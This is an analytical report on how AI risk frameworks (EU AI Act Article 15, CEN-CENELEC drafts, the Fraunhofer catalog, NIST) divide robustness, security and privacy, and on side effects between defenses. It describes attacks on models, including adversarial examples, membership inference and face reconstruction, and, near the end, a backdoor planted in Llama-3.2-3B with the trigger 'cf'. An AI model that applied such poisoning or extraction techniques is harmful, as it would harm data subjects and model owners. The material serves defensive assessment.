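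Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page). Cars fall under separate approval rules, so the article does not directly apply to the pedestrian detector, but the same cases are useful for testing how it divides the subject.

The fourth paragraph, on robustness, says that systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. This would cover fog, as well as backup and fail-safe plans, which the catalog places under functional safety.

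The fifth paragraph covers cybersecurity, meaning resilience against unauthorized third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Its list of threats includes adversarial examples, so the sticker on the coat is a security problem here, although the catalog assigns it to reliability. The list also includes poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality, so encryption fits most naturally under this paragraph.

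The spoiled chatbot fits less well, even if it were part of a high-risk system. The fourth paragraph covers systems that keep learning, but it addresses biased outputs that return as inputs, and the chatbot's trouble began with users' messages. The fifth covers data poisoning only by unauthorized third parties, and it is debatable whether users are unauthorized when the operator has invited them to chat.

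Harm to health and safety is covered mainly by the risk management that Article 9 requires, and Article 15 does not list safety as a separate item. Its sentence on fail-safe plans is also weaker than it seems, because it states only that redundancy "may" provide robustness. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 8 to 15 into 111 statements and keeps 87 as real requirements. It excludes statements with "may" because they grant permission and impose no duty. By that rule, Article 15 allows a fail-safe plan but does not require one, whereas the catalog requires a stop function for every system with a high safety rating.

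Schnitzer and colleagues also had four raters identify which requirements address risk sources specific to AI. Only a minority do, and most of the rest concern procedures and paperwork. Article 15 covers the widest range of AI-specific risk sources, so a vague boundary within it affects a large share of the technical work.

Legal scholars disagree on the vocabulary. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the fourth paragraph as covering unintentional causes and the fifth as covering intentional ones. They point out that this conflicts with the EU Cybersecurity Act, which defines cyber threats broadly enough to include accidents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) includes resistance to deliberate interference in "robustness" and separates adversarial from non-adversarial robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the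 AI Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions are not specific enough.

These differences affect how a developer presents test results. Suppose one report covers both noisy images and deliberately manipulated ones. Under Nolte and colleagues' reading, the results on noisy images support a claim about robustness, and the results on manipulated images support a claim about cybersecurity. They also note that the duties in Article 15 apply to the whole system, while research on robustness usually tests a model alone. A good score for the detector is therefore only part of the evidence about the car.

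According to recital 77 in the EU AI Act's explanatory text, a developer whose product meets the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products can use this to show compliance with the Act's cybersecurity requirement (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). The requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply separately. A company that makes an AI camera could therefore reuse its evidence on encryption, but it would need new evidence that the camera works in fog.

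### The European standards at the end of 2026

Technical standards are supposed to make Article 15 precise enough to check. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, to write them, and its *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately among the subjects to cover. Once the EU has officially cited such a standard, a developer who follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

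CEN and CENELEC's work on the standards is late. In October 2025 they decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the main standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards portal, shows that by July 2026 the standard on quality management, EN 18286, had been published, but those on risk management and cybersecurity were still drafts. EN 18286 came into force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It covers how a company organizes its work, so it does not specify how robust a system must be.

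Standards work is further along for cybersecurity than for robustness. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, and publication was at that point planned for January 2027. It covers the fifth paragraph of Article 15, including adversarial examples, but not conventional security for the surrounding IT infrastructure. A developer therefore needs other standards for much of what the Fraunhofer catalog lists under integrity and availability.

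Portail Qualité lists no separate robustness standard among the major European projects, although another document may cover the subject. It lists a published international series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, and an unfinished one on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TS 22440. An international standard does not carry the EU's legal presumption of conformity unless the EU adopts it for that purpose. For now, developers have a detailed European draft on deliberate attacks, such as stickers that fool a camera, but no obvious equivalent on natural conditions such as fog.

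Under the Act's original timetable, these requirements were to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act to simplify its implementation, so the current dates are those in the amended text.

### The EU expert group and NIST

The 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group use a much broader category. "Technical robustness and safety", one of their seven requirements, includes resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy and reliability. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) keeps this heading for Article 15 and uses it to cover a system's ability to work under normal and adverse conditions, resist manipulation and recover safely from failure. Its tests include putting the system under extreme loads,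 checking for changes in the data and "chaos engineering", in which testers deliberately cause faults in a realistic environment.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "valid and reliable", "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, out of seven in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. It puts robustness under "valid and reliable", and adversarial examples and data poisoning under "secure and resilient". NIST also treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, much as the catalog's safety chapter builds on the risk analysis from its reliability chapter.

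The frameworks place the same two events as follows:

| Framework | Detector misses a person in fog | Sticker makes the detector miss a person |
|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer catalog | Reliability, with the car's response under functional safety | Reliability by cause, with further measures under security |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness | Cybersecurity |
| NIST framework | Valid and reliable; safe | Secure and resilient; safe |
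| EU expert group | Technical robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety |

Two reports can therefore both have a "robustness" section but cover different events in it. Someone comparing them has to check whether each one includes deliberate manipulation. The expert group's broad heading avoids the boundary dispute, but it can hide a lack of evidence about attacks if a developer fills the section with excellent results on accuracy.

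### Dividing by cause, by consequence or by place

Classifying failures by cause helps whoever has to repair the system. If manipulated images and odd shadows exploit the same weakness, an engineer should know about both before retraining the model. But this works only for causes that somebody has thought of. A stop function can prevent an accident with an unforeseen cause, so it has no natural place in a list of causes. Article 15 classifies failures by whether an attacker is involved. This helps estimate likelihood, since attackers adapt to defenses and natural conditions such as fog do not, but it separates failures that may need the same repair.

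Grouping risks by consequence makes it easier to see who could get hurt and how badly. It is the best basis for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because someone in the road is equally injured whether fog or a sticker caused the collision. But it can hide a cause shared by different harms. The same stolen weights can help one attacker cause a collision and another reconstruct personal data, and an assessment that covers injury and privacy in separate chapters may miss the connection. Any harm missing from the list, such as an insult from a chatbot, is also easy to overlook.

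Dividing measures by their place in the system makes it clear what each test covers and which team is responsible for each part, such as the detector or the brakes. The weak point is the connection between parts. For example, nobody may have linked a warning to the brakes. The categories also depend on how the system is built. If engineers move a plausibility check from the surrounding software into the AI component, it changes from a safety measure to a reliability measure, although the risk to pedestrians may be the same. In a car where one neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands, much less would count as safety.

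The catalog uses all three divisions. It rates dimensions by consequence, analyzes many malfunctions by cause and assigns most measures by place. This is sensible because each decision uses the division that suits it, but readers must know which division applies at each point and follow references to find the rest of the argument.

For each type of attack, CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard has separate headings for preventing it, detecting it, responding to it, resolving it and controlling its effects. These form a grid of causes and kinds of intervention, where a developer who can detect poisoned data but has no planned response will find an empty cell. The same method could cover causes that don't involve an attacker. A developer could add a row for fog, with varied training images under prevention, the domain check under detection and the stop function under response.

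## Ways to record a measure that serves several risks

When a measure helps against several risks, the developer has to decide where to document it and how people examining the other risks will find it. Assessment frameworks use four main methods. The developer can document the measure once and refer to it from elsewhere, mark it in a table of measures and risks, label it with the risks it concerns, or arrange the whole record by topic or stage of development instead of by risk.

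Suppose a company runs an online face recognition service. Customers submit photographs, and the service names the people it recognizes and keeps learning from the photographs. Each customer can submit at most 1,000 images a day. This limit makes it harder to corrupt the service or copy its model, and it may also protect the people whose faces were in the training data.

### Documenting once and referring to it

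Poretschkin and colleagues let developers document a measure in one risk area and refer to it from the others where it helps. This saves work, but the greater benefit is probably consistency. If the developer changes a limit, it has only one document to correct, and the old figure doesn't remain in another chapter.

The catalog's main entry for such a limit is under integrity and availability [S-R-IA-ME-10], together with user registration and access rights. The developer must describe the limit and justify it with the number of queries (here, submitted images) an attacker would need to reconstruct sensitive information or corrupt the data. A developer who sets no limit must explain why the system does not need one [S-R-IA-CR-03].

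Five data protection measures refer to this entry. Two protect personal data (PD), and the other three protect business-relevant information (BI), such as trade secrets and licensed data.

| Data protection measure | What it should prevent | Use of the query limit |
|---|---|---|
| [DP-R-PD-ME-07] | The system's output repeats personal training data | The developer may refer to it |
| [DP-R-PD-ME-09] | An attacker reconstructs personal data through targeted queries | The developer may refer to it |
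| [DP-R-BI-ME-07] | The system's output repeats business-relevant training data | The developer may refer to it |
| [DP-R-BI-ME-10] | An attacker extracts business-relevant information through targeted queries | The developer may refer to it |
| [DP-R-BI-ME-11] | An attacker copies the model | The developer must show how far it protects the model |

The last two rows describe similar attacks but have different requirements. For [DP-R-BI-ME-10], the developer must document the measures against leaks and can do so by referring to the query limit. For [DP-R-BI-ME-11], the developer must demonstrate how well the limit protects the model, given what the public already knows about the system. A reference is enough to locate the evidence, but the developer must argue separately that the evidence is good enough for a second risk, because that risk may call for a much lower limit.

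Suppose that tests of the face recognition service give these invented results:

- To corrupt the service, an attacker must submit 30,000 manipulated images within a week. One customer can submit only 7,000, so the limit works.
- To copy the model, an attacker needs 60,000 answers but can take as long as necessary. The limit stretches the attack to 60 days, which helps if the company would notice the unusual use by then.
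- To reconstruct one person's face from the training data, an attacker needs 600 answers. The limit allows this in less than a day.

The developer could correctly cite the same well-documented limit for all of these attacks, but the limit does almost nothing to protect the faces. The justification under integrity might not show this, because there the developer has to consider leaked data only if the leak makes manipulation easier [S-R-IA-RI-01], and a picture of someone's face would not.

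The problem should become apparent later, because the developer must assess in the data protection summary whether the security measures help against data protection risks [DP-S]. It can also become apparent sooner. Poretschkin and colleagues list query limits among the possible criteria for protecting personal data [DP-R-PD-CR-01], so the developer could set a target of, say, 100 images a day. An assessor who followed the reference and found a limit of 1,000 would immediately see that the system missed the target.

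References make more work for readers, who may have to follow a chain of them, for example from [DP-R-BI-ME-10] to [DP-R-PD-ME-09] and then to the query limit. In a long file, some references will be wrong. They also lead in only one direction. The entry for the query limit lists the security criteria it should meet but none of the five data protection measures, so an engineer who raises the limit to 5,000 will not learn from this entry that other claims need rechecking. The developer can add a list of the places that refer to the limit, but someone then has to keep the references in both directions up to date.

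A reference may also leave out something the measure depends on. The query limit works only if the company can tell its users apart, because one attacker with ten accounts could submit 70,000 images a week, more than enough to corrupt the service. [S-R-IA-ME-10] covers this too, but a data protection officer who reads only that "a query limit exists" would miss it.

Finally, references cover only the connections that somebody has noticed. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that attackers can reconstruct a training image from the scores a face recognition model gives to each possible answer. Their entry on copying the model [DP-R-BI-ME-11] includes the simple remedy of returning only the best answer instead of all the scores. The entry on reconstructing personal data [DP-R-PD-ME-09] does not refer to this remedy, although it would probably help more there than the query limit.

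### Tables that cross-reference measures and risks

A table with measures as rows and risks as columns, like the one for the pedestrian detector, shows which risks each measure addresses and which measures address each risk. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes such tables for IT-Grundschutz, the scheme from which the Fraunhofer catalog takes its protection requirement. One is its *Cross-Reference Table for Elementary Threats of the IT-Grundschutz Compendium Edition 2022* (2023). The tables match the scheme's security requirements with "elementary threats", basic dangers such as fire (G 0.1) and water (G 0.3) in BSI's *Elementare Gefährdungen* (2020).

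Such tables are practical because the list of threats is short. BSI condensed five longer catalogs, which Münch describes in *Elementare Gefährdungen*, into 46 elementary threats. Some of the earlier threats were so general that almost every module (a set of requirements for one subject) cited them, while others concerned a single aspect of a single module. The modules and the scheme's method of risk analysis both build on the new list, according to BSI (2017), so every table can use the same column headings.

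The following small table for a server room uses three of the real threats. The requirements and marks are invented.

| Requirement | Fire (G 0.1) | Water (G 0.3) | Pollution, dust, corrosion (G 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke and water alarms | × | × | |
| Servers on raised racks | | × | |
| Visitor register | | | |

The empty column shows that nobody has done anything about dust. The empty row is harder to interpret. The visitor register may be unnecessary, or it may protect against theft, which the list of threats should then include. An assessor should ask about both possibilities before telling the company to drop the register.

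A mark can also be misleading. The server room's fire column has one, but it is for an alarm, which does not put out a fire. Anyone who checks only for empty columns will miss this and approve the room.

Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as electronic passports, addresses both problems. The developer lists the threats to the product, the security policies it must support and the assumptions about its surroundings, then sets security objectives and traces them to this list. Every objective must trace to at least one item, which rules out empty rows, and every item must have at least one objective, which rules out empty columns.

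The developer must also justify the tracing by showing that a threat is under control if the product and its surroundings meet all the objectives traced to that threat. The fire alarm alone would fail this test, so the company would need to add an extinguisher or some other way to stop the fire.

In a Common Criteria example, threat T17 is an attacker reading confidential information on its way from A to B. Objective OT12 requires the product to keep all information sent between A and B confidential. An assessor can go from T17 to OT12, or from OT12 back to T17 to see why the objective exists. Justifying the link takes one sentence because the objective almost repeats the threat.

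Most cases need more work. Another threat in the standard is a hacker who copies confidential files from a company's network. OT12 does not help against this threat because the files are not being sent anywhere. The developer needs a further objective, such as restricting access to the files, and has to explain why it is enough.

Under Common Criteria, a developer can counter a threat by removing it, by making an attack less likely or more difficult, or by limiting the damage, for instance with backups or insurance. The marks for encryption and insurance may therefore look the same, although only encryption keeps the information secret. An assessor has to read the justification to see how each measure counters the threat.

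The standard repeats the procedure at a more detailed level, where the developer translates the product's objectives into functional requirements, traces each requirement to an objective, and justifies the result. Some requirements have dependencies, meaning that a developer who uses one generally needs certain others as well. A similar rule for the pedestrian detector would have linked the domain check to the stop function.

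Even careful tracing has limits. Common Criteria evaluations do not cover how the list of threats was drawn up, so a threat that nobody thought of has no column in the table. Evaluators also treat assumptions about the product's surroundings as true without testing them, though they can object to unrealistic ones. If users write down their passwords despite an assumption that they won't, a threat may succeed even though the table has no gaps.

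Tables also take a lot of work to fill in. With 46 threats and 100 requirements, a developer has 4,600 cells to consider, and most will be empty. Each new requirement adds another 46.

Software could do some of the checking, and IT-Grundschutz is moving toward a format that would make this easier. Its successor, Grundschutz++, replaces the PDF modules with three catalog files in OSCAL, a machine-readable format for security requirements, according to heise online's *BSI publishes first guide for IT Basic Protection++*. A program could search these files for empty rows and columns if they record which threats each requirement addresses.

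IT-Grundschutz and Grundschutz++ will both be in use for several years. *Grundschutz++*, a presentation by BSI employee Oppelt, gives April 2026 for the start of the pilot phase, October 2026 for publication of the new method, and October 2031 as the deadline for obtaining certification under the old scheme. *Grundschutz++: BSI names date for certification from 2027*, by Puppe, reports that certification under the new scheme should be possible from early 2027. The first guide to Grundschutz++ is only for pilot projects, so an organization that follows the 2023 edition of IT-Grundschutz has no reason yet to rebuild its records.

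### Labels on each measure

A developer can record much the same connections without a large table by listing the relevant risks beside each measure. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, does this. It supplements the general 2023 framework with guidance on systems that generate text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks and suggests actions against them, grouped under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), with one or more risk labels beside each action.

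One action in the part on security, MS-2.7-007, is to have people attack the system to see how well it resists, for example by trying to make it write malicious code or trying to manipulate what it learns. The action is labelled "Information Security", "Harmful Bias and Homogenization" and "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", so someone responsible for hateful content can find it by its label without reading the whole part on security.

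Such actions are common. A count of all the suggested actions in the profile gives the following result:

| Risk labels on the action | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 69 |
| 3 | 35 |
| 4 or more | 21 |
| Total | 212 |

The 212 actions have 431 risk labels, or about two each, and 125 actions (59 percent) have more than one. The action with the most labels, using a purpose-built testing environment, has seven. In the security part, seven of the nine actions have at least two. A one-to-one mapping therefore wouldn't fit most of the actions NIST suggests, even though the risk categories are quite broad.

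The number of actions labelled with a risk is a poor guide to the size of that risk. "Information Integrity", which concerns false or misleading content, appears on more than 70 actions, while environmental impact appears on only 4, probably because the working group behind the profile concentrated on four subjects, including tracking where content comes from. A company that set its priorities by the number of labels would be copying the working group's choice of subjects.

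Labels are easy to add, which may be why some are missing. None of the profile's three actions for examining privacy risk has the label "Data Privacy". The first, MS-2.10-001, is to test whether an attacker can extract training data, copy the model or obtain personal information. Its labels are "Human-AI Configuration", "Information Integrity" and "Intellectual Property". If the face recognition company searched the profile for "Data Privacy", it would miss the test most likely to show that an attacker can reconstruct a face in 600 queries.

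Another action has the label "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the 12 risks. A fixed list of permitted labels would prevent this kind of error, but it would not catch the missing privacy labels, because the labels those actions do have are all valid. Finding the missing labels takes either a reader who knows what each action is for or a rule that somebody must explain every label and every omission. Such a rule would make labeling almost as laborious as filling in a table.

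A program can turn labels into a table with one row for each action and one column for each risk. A table built from the profile's labels would have no empty rows or columns, since every action has a label and every risk has at least a few actions. It would pass the two tracing rules of Common Criteria. But NIST doesn't justify the individual labels, so a reader can't tell whether the four actions on environmental impact are enough.

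### Ordering by topic or stage

The developer can order the record by topic or stage of development instead of by risk. Each measure then appears once, next to the work it belongs to. The query limit would go under operation, and a check of the training images would go under data, whatever risks they reduce.

National audit offices have good reason to work this way because they need to examine whole government projects without starting again for every risk. In these projects, an AI model is usually one part of a larger IT system. According to the INTOSAI Journal article *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Norway's audit office developed the white paper of the same name with data scientists from its counterparts in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

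The white paper contains an audit catalog that suggests audit topics based on risks and describes how to carry out the tests, according to AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*. The work is therefore organized by topic, and risks help determine what the auditor examines. A spreadsheet guides auditors through the parts of the audit. The intended readers know some quantitative methods but need not be experts in machine learning.

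Suppose a city uses face recognition at the entrance to its offices. An auditor can ask once where the training images came from, who agreed to their use and which groups rarely appear in them. The answers bear on data protection, fairness and reliability. If the assessment is organized by risk, three people might ask the same engineer overlapping questions and record slightly different answers.

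The audit offices had some experience to draw on, including pilot audits, according to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof. That experience was probably limited, since *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, by Britain's National Audit Office, reported that the office's auditors were not finding many examples of machine learning in government decisions. A more recent proposal for audit offices, *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing AI algorithms*, covers a system's whole life cycle and includes large language models.

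The Fraunhofer catalog has a short section ordered by topic, the AI profile, which gives an outside assessor an overview of the system before the assessment begins. In [PF-T-FA-02], the developer describes the system's surroundings, including how far people operate or supervise it. The city might write that a guard checks every match before opening the door. Poretschkin and colleagues let developers refer to the profile wherever something in it counts as a measure, so the sentence about the guard could support claims about reliability, fairness, and the division of tasks between people and AI.

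It would not support them very well, however, because the profile is deliberately brief and Poretschkin and colleagues do not intend it as the basis for a full assessment. An assessor who wants to rely on the guard must find out how many wrong matches the guard notices, and whether that number is the same for people of different skin colors. A topic record can hold this information only if someone asks each question with a particular risk in mind.

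Ordering by topic also hides risks that nobody has addressed. Such a risk leaves an empty column in a table of measures and risks, or an empty chapter in a record ordered by risk. In a record ordered by topic, every chapter can be full even if no measure protects against face reconstruction. The documentation cards proposed by Brajovic and colleagues have the same weakness because they follow the course of development. Developers can avoid it by adding risk labels to the entries, much as NIST does with the actions it orders by function.

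### Size and direction

None of the four methods requires a developer to record how much a measure raises or lowers each risk. In the pedestrian example, the new training images halved the errors on corrupted input and reduced the recognition gap for children by a third, but a cross-reference table would have the same mark for both.

When a developer uses references, the original documentation may state how much a measure reduces a risk, but usually only for the risk the developer had in mind when writing it. A justification under Common Criteria has to go further and show that the objectives together are enough, but its conclusion is still a yes or a no. A reader may learn that a threat is under control without learning whether the product would remain safe if one of its protections failed. Entries in a record ordered by topic may not name the risks at all, which leaves the developer no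 place to state how much the measure reduces each one.

Labels are particularly unclear about whether an action reduces or increases a risk. In action MG-2.2-009, NIST suggests considering synthetic data, and the action's five labels include "Data Privacy" and "Harmful Bias and Homogenization". NIST explains that synthetic data can protect privacy by keeping personal information out of the training set, but also warns against making the data too uniform. Anyone who counted labels would score both as benefits, although the first marks a risk that the action should reduce and the second, at least partly, a risk that it could increase.

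Under the Fraunhofer catalog, the developer must document in the summary of a dimension whether that dimension's measures could harm other dimensions [S-S, DP-S]. An engineer who looks up only the query limit may not find that warning.

A fuller record of the query limit could look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Risk | Direction | Effect of allowing 1,000 images per customer per day |
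|---|---|---|
| Someone corrupts the service | Lower | One customer can submit 7,000 images a week, and an attack needs 30,000 |
| Someone copies the model | Lower | The attack takes at least 60 days |
| Someone reconstructs a face | Almost unchanged | The attack needs 600 images, less than one day's allowance |
| Honest customers cannot use the service | Higher | One customer in 50 reaches the limit on the busiest day |

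An ordinary cross-reference table could show the first three rows as identical marks. It would probably omit the last row, since such tables usually list only the risks that a measure is meant to lower.

Records may omit these effects mainly because someone has to measure them. The effects can also change while the safeguard stays the same. If researchers publish a method that copies the model with 10,000 answers, the time needed to copy it falls from 60 days to 10, although the limit is still 1,000 answers a day and every reference to it is still correct. The developer therefore needs to record the date of each figure and the attack that the testers used.

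## Measures that lower one risk and raise another

The daily query limit on the face recognition service locks out a few honest customers on busy days. Side effects inside the model are easier to miss. Training a model to resist manipulated images may also make it easier for an attacker to find out whose photographs the model learned from. Tests with manipulated images will show the improved resistance but not this privacy risk.

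In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) collected published examples of such side effects and looked for a common cause. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security. Their framework covers eight risks and is mainly for classifiers, which are models that assign each input to a category such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian".

Three of the risks concern security: evasion (fooling the model with an altered input, such as the sticker on the pedestrian's coat), poisoning of the training data, and model theft.

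Four of the risks concern privacy. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, which is sensitive if the data came from an addiction clinic, for example. Data reconstruction recovers the records themselves. Attribute inference reveals a person's hidden characteristic, such as race, and distribution inference reveals a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of women. The eighth risk is discrimination, here meaning that the model behaves differently for different groups of people.

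The table below summarizes the evidence Duddu and colleagues found on seven measures. It omits the effects of adversarial training and differential privacy on poisoning risk, where the evidence is mixed.

| Measure | Chosen against | Other risks that tend to be higher | Other risks that tend to be lower | No studies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (training on manipulated inputs) | Evasion | Model theft, membership inference, data reconstruction, distribution inference, discrimination | | Attribute inference |
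| Outlier removal (discarding unusual training records) | Poisoning | Membership inference, attribute inference, discrimination | Evasion | Model theft, data reconstruction, distribution inference |
| Watermarking (planting records that later prove ownership) | Model theft | Poisoning, all four privacy risks, discrimination | | Evasion |
| Fingerprinting (comparing a suspected copy with the original) | Model theft | Evasion, membership inference | | Poisoning, the other three privacy risks, discrimination |
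| Differential privacy (limiting the influence of each record) | Membership inference, data reconstruction | Evasion, discrimination | Attribute inference, distribution inference | Model theft |
| Group fairness (training for equal results across groups) | Discrimination | Evasion, poisoning, membership inference | Attribute inference, distribution inference | Model theft, data reconstruction |
| Explanations (showing what led to an answer) | Discrimination | Evasion, poisoning, model theft, membership inference, data reconstruction, attribute inference | | Distribution inference |

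The table lists 27 harmful side effects and only 5 helpful ones. This probably exaggerates the harm, since researchers have more reason to publish unexpected harms than unexpected benefits. Some entries also have weaker evidence than others. Duddu and colleagues inferred watermarking's effects on the four privacy risks from studies of poisoning, because nobody had tested them.

Watermarking a model is close to a form of poisoning. The developer plants a few odd records with wrong labels in the training data, and can later prove ownership by showing that a suspected copy gives the same wrong answers. This works only if the model is open to poisoning. Some fingerprints likewise rely on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool the model, so making the model harder to fool weakens them.

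### Overfitting and memorization

Duddu and colleagues conjecture that two properties of trained models, overfitting and memorization, underlie these side effects. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data:

overfitting = accuracy on the training data − accuracy on new data

If software for sorting patient letters sorts 99 percent of its training letters correctly but only 90 percent of new ones, the gap is 9 percentage points.

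Memorization concerns a single record:

memorization = chance of a correct answer after training with the record − chance after training without it

Suppose a developer trains the letter-sorting model 100 times with a certain letter and 100 times without it. The model sorts the letter correctly in 95 of the runs that included it, but in only 20 of the runs that did not. The letter's memorization score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. The model gets the letter right mainly because it was in the training data, not because the model learned a general rule that covers it. Models are most likely to memorize rare or mislabeled records.

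Overfitting and memorization can each occur without the other, as Duddu and colleagues show with small artificial datasets. Real models usually do both, which helps attackers because the model then responds differently to its training data than to new data. A measure that changes how much a model overfits or memorizes therefore changes how much an attacker can learn.

To predict a side effect, Duddu and colleagues look for factors that link the measure to the risk, such as the size of the model or the number of rare records. They note whether the measure raises or lowers each factor, and whether the risk rises or falls as that factor increases. They predict more risk if the two directions match and less if they differ. When factors give conflicting predictions, an expert has to decide which factor matters most.

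### Adversarial training and the people in the training data

In adversarial training of the pedestrian detector, a program searches for the small alteration to each training image that causes the largest error, within a fixed limit on how much the image may change. The developer then trains the detector to give the right answer for the altered image, and repeats the process many times. The detector's answer then stays the same under larger alterations to the training images, so an attacker has to change an image more to fool it.

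The same training can compromise the privacy of the people in the images. The model has to give the right answer for many altered versions of each image, which is hard if the image is unusual, and it can do this by memorizing those versions. Some training images then have more influence on the model, and its answers differ more between images it was trained on and images it was not. An attacker can submit a photograph of someone and check the model's confidence. Unusually high confidence suggests that the photograph was in the training data.

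More training data reduces this effect, and a larger model increases it. However, according to one study in the survey, choosing a smaller adversarially trained model makes data reconstruction easier. Adversarial training also tends to help some categories more than others, and the difference grows when the developer allows larger alterations.

Six factors in Duddu and colleagues' framework link adversarial training to membership inference. Four of them, including the wider margin around most training images, point to a lower risk. The other two, the size of the model and the difference between its answers on training data and new data, point to a higher risk. Experiments have found a higher risk. The framework matches this result only if an expert gives priority to the difference in answers, because most inference attacks exploit it. The framework is therefore more convincing as an explanation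 of known side effects than as a way to predict new ones.

### Differential privacy, accuracy, fairness and robustness

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. If a hospital trains a model once with a patient's record and once without it, no outcome may be much more likely in one case than in the other. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), sets the limit. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. This factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and almost 3,000 when ε = 8, so the guarantee is far weaker at the higher value.

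Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training procedure. At each step, a program calculates how each record would change the model, scales down any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise. The model memorizes less, so membership inference and data reconstruction become harder. The privacy guarantee is weaker if records are related or the same record appears several times.

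The model also becomes less accurate, and the loss is often uneven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit on each change is 1. A typical patient letter would cause a change of 0.8, so the limit does not affect it. A letter in a rare format would cause a change of 4, so it loses three quarters of its influence. If most letters from one small clinic have this format, the software will learn to sort that clinic's letters less well. In several studies in the survey, the accuracy gap between minority and majority groups grew, and in one of them it grew further as the privacy budget shrank. Members of small categories can also get weaker privacy protection.

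This is one of the best-known side effects, but Duddu and colleagues' prediction method does not cover it. Their factor for rare records counts small categories, such as an uncommon type of letter, which may not correspond to a minority of people.

Training with differential privacy can also make a model less robust. It tends to leave less margin around the training records, so smaller alterations can fool the model. Some tests miss this because they search for alterations using gradients, which show how the model's error changes with the input. Differentially private training can make the gradients useless for this search without making the model any harder to fool by other methods. One study in the survey found that differentially private models can be robust with the right training settings.

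The evidence on poisoning was mixed until recently. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for testing a measure against risks it was not designed for. In one experiment, they adapted Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. They then planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces an answer of the attacker's choice, by inserting the meaningless string "cf" into some of the 67,349 training records and giving all the altered records the same label.

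| Planted records | Backdoor works without differential privacy | With ε = 8 | With ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

Differential privacy is meant to protect privacy, but it also almost eliminated a backdoor created with 67 poisoned records. It had no effect against 3,367 records, because it limits the influence of each record but not the combined influence of thousands that push the model in the same direction. It also reduced accuracy by up to 2 percentage points with ε = 8 and up to 7.6 points with ε = 1. A developer who tested only the smaller attack would overestimate the protection against poisoning, and testing only the larger one would lead them to miss it entirely.

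### Predicting side effects before measuring them

Duddu and colleagues used their framework to predict two side effects that nobody had studied, and then tested both on census data.

Researchers expected group fairness to make data reconstruction harder, but only if the data had few columns, since records with many columns are hard to reconstruct anyway. They trained a model on 15,470 people to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. To make it fairer, they trained a second model to guess race and sex from the predictions, and adjusted the first until the guesses were little better than chance. An attacker, who had data on another 7,735 people to practice on, then tried to reconstruct the original records from the predictions.

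With 10 columns, fairness training made the attack less accurate, raising the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 columns, the error was 0.93 with or without fairness training, and with 30 columns the two errors were 0.94 and 0.95. These results matched the prediction, including the condition under which the benefit would disappear. In the 10-column test, fairness training also lowered the model's own accuracy from 84.4 to 78.0 percent.

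Researchers also expected explanations to make it easier to infer overall properties of the training data, which is called distribution inference. In a test, an attacker saw only the explanations, which were scores for how much each column had influenced a prediction. The attacker had to use these scores to tell whether women made up 50 percent of the training data or some other share. For most shares, the attacker did better than the 50 percent accuracy expected from guessing.

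The size of the leak varied greatly. When the alternative share was 10 percent women, the attacker was right 65 to 81 percent of the time with 15 columns, depending on the type of explanation, but only 50 to 60 percent of the time with 35. The smallest neural network leaked almost nothing, while with the largest the attacker was right 70 to 74 percent of the time. Duddu and colleagues compared the attack with guessing, so the test shows that explanations leak information, but not how much they add to what an attacker could already learn from the predictions.

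Waheed and colleagues later examined three more pairs, and the results were less clear:

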